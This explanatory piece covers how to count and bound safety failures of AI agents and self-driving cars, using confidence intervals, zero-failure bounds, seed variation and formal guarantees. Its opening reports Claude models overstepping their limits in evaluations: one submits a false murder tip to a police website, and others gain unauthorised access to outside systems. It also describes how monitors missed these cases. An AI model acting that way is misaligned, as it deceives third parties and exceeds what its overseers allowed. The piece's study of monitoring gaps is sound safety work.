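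In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July 2026 it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found it in its test logs on 28 September. That was 72 days after the event, so a count made in July or August would have missed it.

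The evaluation's instructions prohibited Claude from logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A monitor that checked only for logins and purchases would not have flagged the false tip, even if it had examined the log on the same day.

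A search for past failures can also miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of the models' actions and found three incidents, which it disclosed in July. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, which evaluates AI models, it discovered that the search had missed some runs with internet access, including one that contained a fourth incident, from January.

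Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Recovering every known case is some evidence that the search works, but it tested the search only on kinds of incident Anthropic had already recognised. The total for January to July was three as of July and four as of August, although the behaviour being counted was the same.

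If a monitor misses some failures, then

recorded failures = actual failures × share detected

The failure ratio is unaffected if the monitor catches the same share of both agents' failures. But a new training method can change which kinds of failure an agent has. Suppose the base model and the tested agent each have 100 failures. The monitor catches 90 of the base model's, which are mostly loud crashes, but only 45 of the tested agent's, which are mostly slow scrapes. The failure ratio is then 45/90, or 0.5, although the two agents failed equally often.

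Researchers can estimate what share of failures a monitor detects by planting known failures in the records and counting how many it finds. The planted failures have to resemble the real ones, or the estimate will be wrong. Researchers can also search the same records in two different ways and compare the results. Suppose one search finds 20 failures, another finds 30, and 12 appear in both. The second search found 12 of the first search's 20, or 60%. If it found 60% of all failures, there are about 50 in total, including about 12 that neither search found. This works only if the searches are independent. If both skip the same logs, as would have happened if Anthropic had repeated its first search with a different program, the estimate will be too low.

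## How sure a count can make us

Even when researchers notice every failure, their count depends partly on luck. If they trained the same two agents again with different random numbers, both counts would change, and so would the failure ratio. A ratio therefore needs an interval, a range of plausible values for the true ratio. The usual choice is a 95% interval, which comes from a method that captures the true value 95% of the time.

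### Twelve failures against forty

Suppose a new method has 12 failures and its base model has 40 over the same number of steps, which gives a failure ratio of 0.30. If each failure happens independently of the others, an approximate 95% interval is

exp( ln(a / b) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b) )

Here a is the new method's count, b is the base model's count, ln is the natural logarithm, and exp is its inverse. The calculation uses logarithms because a ratio can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit. On a logarithmic scale, 0.5 and 2 are equally far from 1. Since ln(0.30) is −1.20 and the square root is 0.33, the range on the logarithmic scale is −1.85 to −0.56, which as a ratio is 0.16 to 0.57. The new method very probably fails less often, but the true reduction could be anywhere from 43% to 84%.

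The same ratio can be much more or less certain, depending on the counts behind it.

| Failures (new method, base model) | Failure ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 10 | 0.30 | 0.08 to 1.09 |
| 12 and 40 | 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.57 |
| 120 and 400 | 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.37 |

With 3 failures for one method and 10 for the other, the interval for the ratio includes 1, so the two methods may be equally safe. Nikonova and colleagues plotted ratios without counts, so nobody can calculate an interval from their figure.

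Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller count. If researchers ran the base model for 100 times as long and recorded 4,000 failures at the same rate, the interval would narrow only to 0.17–0.53. To narrow it much further, they would have to run the new method for longer.

The formula also gives too narrow an interval if researchers count one incident as several failures. Suppose that in each of the 12 and 40 failures, a robot leans on a shelf for ten steps. Counting unsafe steps gives 120 against 400 and an interval of 0.24 to 0.37, although the number of incidents is the same.

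### No failures in 10,000 episodes

The formula doesn't work when a count is zero, because it would require dividing by zero. Researchers can instead work out the highest failure rate that is still plausible. If an agent fails with probability p in each of n independent episodes, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

upper 95% bound ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 episodes without a failure, the bound is 0.0003, or about one failure in 3,300 episodes.

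That may be good enough if a failure means a scratched bumper, but it isn't for a rare disaster. If people then run the agent for a million episodes, the test result is compatible with as many as 300 disasters. An agent that causes a disaster once in 100,000 episodes has a 90% chance of causing none during the test, and would cause about ten in the next million episodes. To show that the rate is below one in a million, researchers would need three million episodes without a failure. If they saw a single failure, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n, and they would need 4.7 million episodes.

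### How many miles without a death

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Smith (2018) quotes the calculation in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is 3/n again, with miles in place of episodes. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, according to Fortune (2016), no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles.

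In a thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on the same mailing list, a researcher objected that the calculation treats the miles driven as the only evidence about the car's safety. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to what they already had reason to believe.

For example, suppose engineers are 90% sure their car causes 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, but see a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that raises this to 10. After 50 million miles without a death, the probability of the flaw falls below 0.1%. Without the engineers' prior knowledge, the same record rules out only rates above 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the rate in the RAND calculation. The engineers' result depends heavily on how dangerous they think the flaw would be. If it would raise the rate to only 2 deaths per 100 million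 miles, the same driving reduces its probability only from 10% to about 4%.

### Waymo's first 271 million miles

Waymo reports that its taxis drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost the distance in the RAND calculation. Over that distance, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas (0.67 per million miles, against 3.77). They had about 183 crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,024. With counts this large, chance has little effect on the estimate. If the human rate is exactly right, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%.

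The human rate is less certain than the interval suggests. Police never hear about some crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raised the human rate using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%, which is outside the interval. Waymo says it can't easily calculate an interval for the correction, and that underreporting may vary by city.

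A comparison of automated cars with human drivers also has to count the same kind of crash for both. Companies must report any contact that causes damage, however slight, while police records of human crashes leave out many minor ones. Researchers at IIHS, an American insurers' institute, dealt with this in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* by judging which crashes were serious enough for a police report. Only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these serious crashes in about 50 million miles.

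Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone are much rarer. Waymo reports about 3 of them where human drivers would have had 58, a reduction of 95%. An exact calculation for such a small count gives an interval of about 85% to 99% for the reduction. Waymo's main results combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't settle the RAND question about deaths alone. Three cities had no fatal or serious-injury crashes, and the 3/n bound gives an upper limit on the rate of these crashes in each.

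| City | Miles driven (millions) | Human rate of serious crashes per million miles | Highest rate still plausible for Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The reduction is 100% in all three cities. The evidence is strong in Los Angeles, but in Austin the bound is only just below the human rate. In Atlanta, cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of the same clean record.

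These figures come from cars in use rather than agents in training, and the baseline is human driving rather than a base model. The human rates also exclude freeways. Waymo updates the cars' software and approves each release separately, so the 271 million miles combine the records of many versions. Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes after 220 million miles, the same reduction Waymo had reported after 170 million, so newer versions don't seem to be worse. But each release starts with no record of its own. After its first 10 million miles without a serious crash, the upper bound on its serious-crash rate would be 0.3 per million miles, which is above the overall human rate of 0.21.

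### Why learning breaks these formulas

The 3/n bound assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure, but a learning agent can change its policy after every few episodes. Suppose an agent fails 40 times in its first 1,000 episodes and never in the next 9,000. Its overall failure rate of 0.4% is too low for the early period and probably too high for the later one. Researchers also cannot use 3/9,000 as a bound for the finished policy, because earlier policies produced most of those episodes. They can get a valid bound by switching off learning and testing the finished policy on new episodes. That bound no longer applies once learning resumes, because the agent may forget what it has learned, as the Pong agent did.

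A simple way to show when failures happened is to report the point in training by which 90% of them had occurred. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026) did this for seven simulated tasks in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. When the agent is in an unsafe state, their method uses an override that looks for the action closest to the agent's own that should lead back to safety.

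| Task | Violations during training | Point by which 90% had occurred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swing up a pendulum | 4,211 | 82% of training |
| Drive a car up a hill | 342 | 82% |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 24 | 7% |
| Hop on one leg | 5,250 | 69% |
| Walk on two legs | 7,289 | 27% |
| Walk on four legs | 105,113 | 53% |
| Control a humanoid | 923 | 21% |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that violations become much less frequent late in training. This is clearly true of the humanoid, whose violation rate was about 35 times lower in the last 10% of training than before. It is less true of the pendulum and the car, whose rate was still about half of what it had been. If violations had been spread evenly, 90% of them would have occurred in the first 90% of training, so a figure of 82% is only a modest improvement.

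The paper gives a single count for each task and doesn't show how much it varies between runs. For the hopping robot, it gives a second count, 3,745, under the same stated safety rule, and doesn't explain the difference. If violations were independent, chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

### Differences between seeds

A seed is one independent repetition of a training run with different random numbers. In one seed, the agent may learn a bad habit early and fail thousands of times because of it, while in another it never learns the habit. Because failures within a run can share a cause in this way, failure counts vary far more between seeds than they would if each failure were independent.

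In the ten-seed tests of SafeExplorer, the training method that relies on a separate recovery controller, the HalfCheetah robot fell 3,899 times per seed on average with ordinary PPO. If falls were independent, the standard deviation between seeds, a measure of their typical distance from the average, would be about 62. The actual standard deviation was 1,573, about 25 times as large.

Daneshmand and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals from the variation between seeds. They used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random set from the original seeds, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. The table compares their intervals with those obtained by applying the formula for independent failures to the total falls over ten seeds.

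| Robot | PPO's falls divided by SafeExplorer's | 95% interval if falls were independent | 95% interval from seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 255 | 217 to 299 | 148 to 491 |
| Ant | 43 | 42.5 to 44.4 | 27 to 79 |
| Go1 | 21 | 20.6 to 21.5 | 18 to 25 |

SafeExplorer's advantage is large enough to be beyond doubt either way. But on Ant, by the formula, the researchers would know the reduction to within about 2%, when it could plausibly be 27% or 79%.

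Even ten seeds can be too few to estimate an average well. Daneshmand and colleagues ran their adapted version of Recovery RL on HalfCheetah in two batches of ten seeds, with the same settings. It averaged 1,298 falls in one batch and 2,852 in the other. A few seeds with very many falls can greatly raise such an average.

### Treating each seed as one result

The remedy is to treat each seed's total as a single observation, however many failures it contains. Suppose the 12 and 40 failures in the first example came from five seeds per method.

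| | Failures in each seed | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New method | 0, 1, 1, 3, 7 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Base model | 2, 4, 6, 10, 18 | 8 | 6.3 |

The failure ratio is still 0.30. To calculate the interval, replace the square root in the earlier formula with

√( (s₁/m₁)² / k + (s₂/m₂)² / k )

where m is each method's mean, s is its standard deviation, and k is the number of seeds. If seeds differed only by chance, this would give roughly the same value as before (0.33). Here it gives 0.63. The multiplier 1.96 also has to rise to about 2.3, because five seeds give only a rough idea of how much seeds vary. The interval is now 0.07 to 1.3, so the new method may be no safer than the base model.

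A different check, which needs no formula, gives a similar answer. If the two methods were equally safe, any five of the ten totals would be equally likely to belong to the new method. There are 252 ways to choose five totals, and 13 of them add up to 12 failures or fewer. Luck alone would produce a result this favourable about 5% of the time, and one this extreme in either direction about 10% of the time.

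Training each seed for longer would produce more failures to count but wouldn't necessarily narrow the interval. For that, the researchers need more seeds.

In 2019, Ray and colleagues used three seeds for each method in each Safety Gym environment. Recent studies that train quickly in simulation, including SafeExplorer and CRAX, normally use ten. To choose that number, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method in CRAX with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight tasks, then calculated how wide the intervals for final reward and cost would have been with fewer seeds. On average, the interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With ten, it was about ±5% on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest.

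A narrow interval from three seeds can also arise by chance. On two of the eight tasks, the first three runs gave similar results, so their interval was narrower than the one from all 20. The researchers could not have known from those three runs that later seeds would give different results.

### A guarantee instead of a count

A count records what has happened, while a mathematical guarantee also covers episodes that nobody has run, provided its assumptions hold. Majumdar and colleagues count violations and also calculate such a guarantee, a lower bound on the probability that the finished policy gets through an episode without entering an unsafe state.

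The bound comes from a barrier function, which works like a warning level. It gives the starting state a low value, η, and every unsafe state a value of at least ν. From one step to the next, it may rise by no more than c on average. Over an episode of T steps,

probability of reaching an unsafe state ≤ (η + cT) / ν

Suppose the level starts at 0.05, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and rises by at most 0.0001 per step on average. After 1,000 steps its average is at most 0.15, so it reaches 1 in at most 15% of episodes. The policy is therefore safe with probability at least 85%.

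The method learns the barrier from the agent's own experience and allows for error in what it has learned. In the experiments, the guaranteed probability of safety ranged from 0.572 for the car on the hill to 0.972 for the pole on the cart. For the four-legged robot it was 0.729, so up to 27% of episodes could be unsafe. The finished policy had no safety violations in its tests, which is consistent with the guarantee because 0.729 is only a lower limit on the probability of safety.

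Ordinary testing could establish the same bound for a simulated robot with fairly little effort. At the 99.999% confidence level the researchers chose, 37 independent test episodes without a violation would show that a fixed policy is safe at least 72.9% of the time, and about 400 would be enough for the 97.2% figure. A bound that doesn't require test episodes is more useful for a physical robot, which might crash during one.

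The guarantee also needs assumptions that the tests don't. The robot's movements, including their randomness, must be regular enough for the method's family of functions to describe them. Majumdar and colleagues say that checking this requires further information about the system. If the family is too simple, the guarantee applies to the family's best approximation of the robot, not to the robot itself.

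In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the race-car study, Vignola and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, both during learning and with the finished policy. Their algorithm draws many random models of how the car might respond to its controls and accepts only policies that stay within a slightly stricter limit in all of them. If at least one model is close enough to the real car, the policy is safe on the real car too.

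The number of models needed is calculated in the same way as the bound after zero failures. If a random model has probability p of being close enough, about 3/p models give a 95% chance that at least one is. This number can be very large, but Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice.

The proof assumes that random disturbances follow a normal distribution, that the designer knows a bound on the initial model's error, and that at least one policy is safe under every model within that bound. It also covers only the expected cost. If each collision has a cost of 1 and the limit on expected cost is 0.01 per episode, the car could still have about 100 collisions in 10,000 episodes even if every policy met the limit.

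For the real race car, Vignola and colleagues replaced the kind of model in their proof with a group of neural networks, which can handle more complicated systems. The proof doesn't cover these networks, so the evidence that the car learned safely is the cost they measured on the track, from three seeds.
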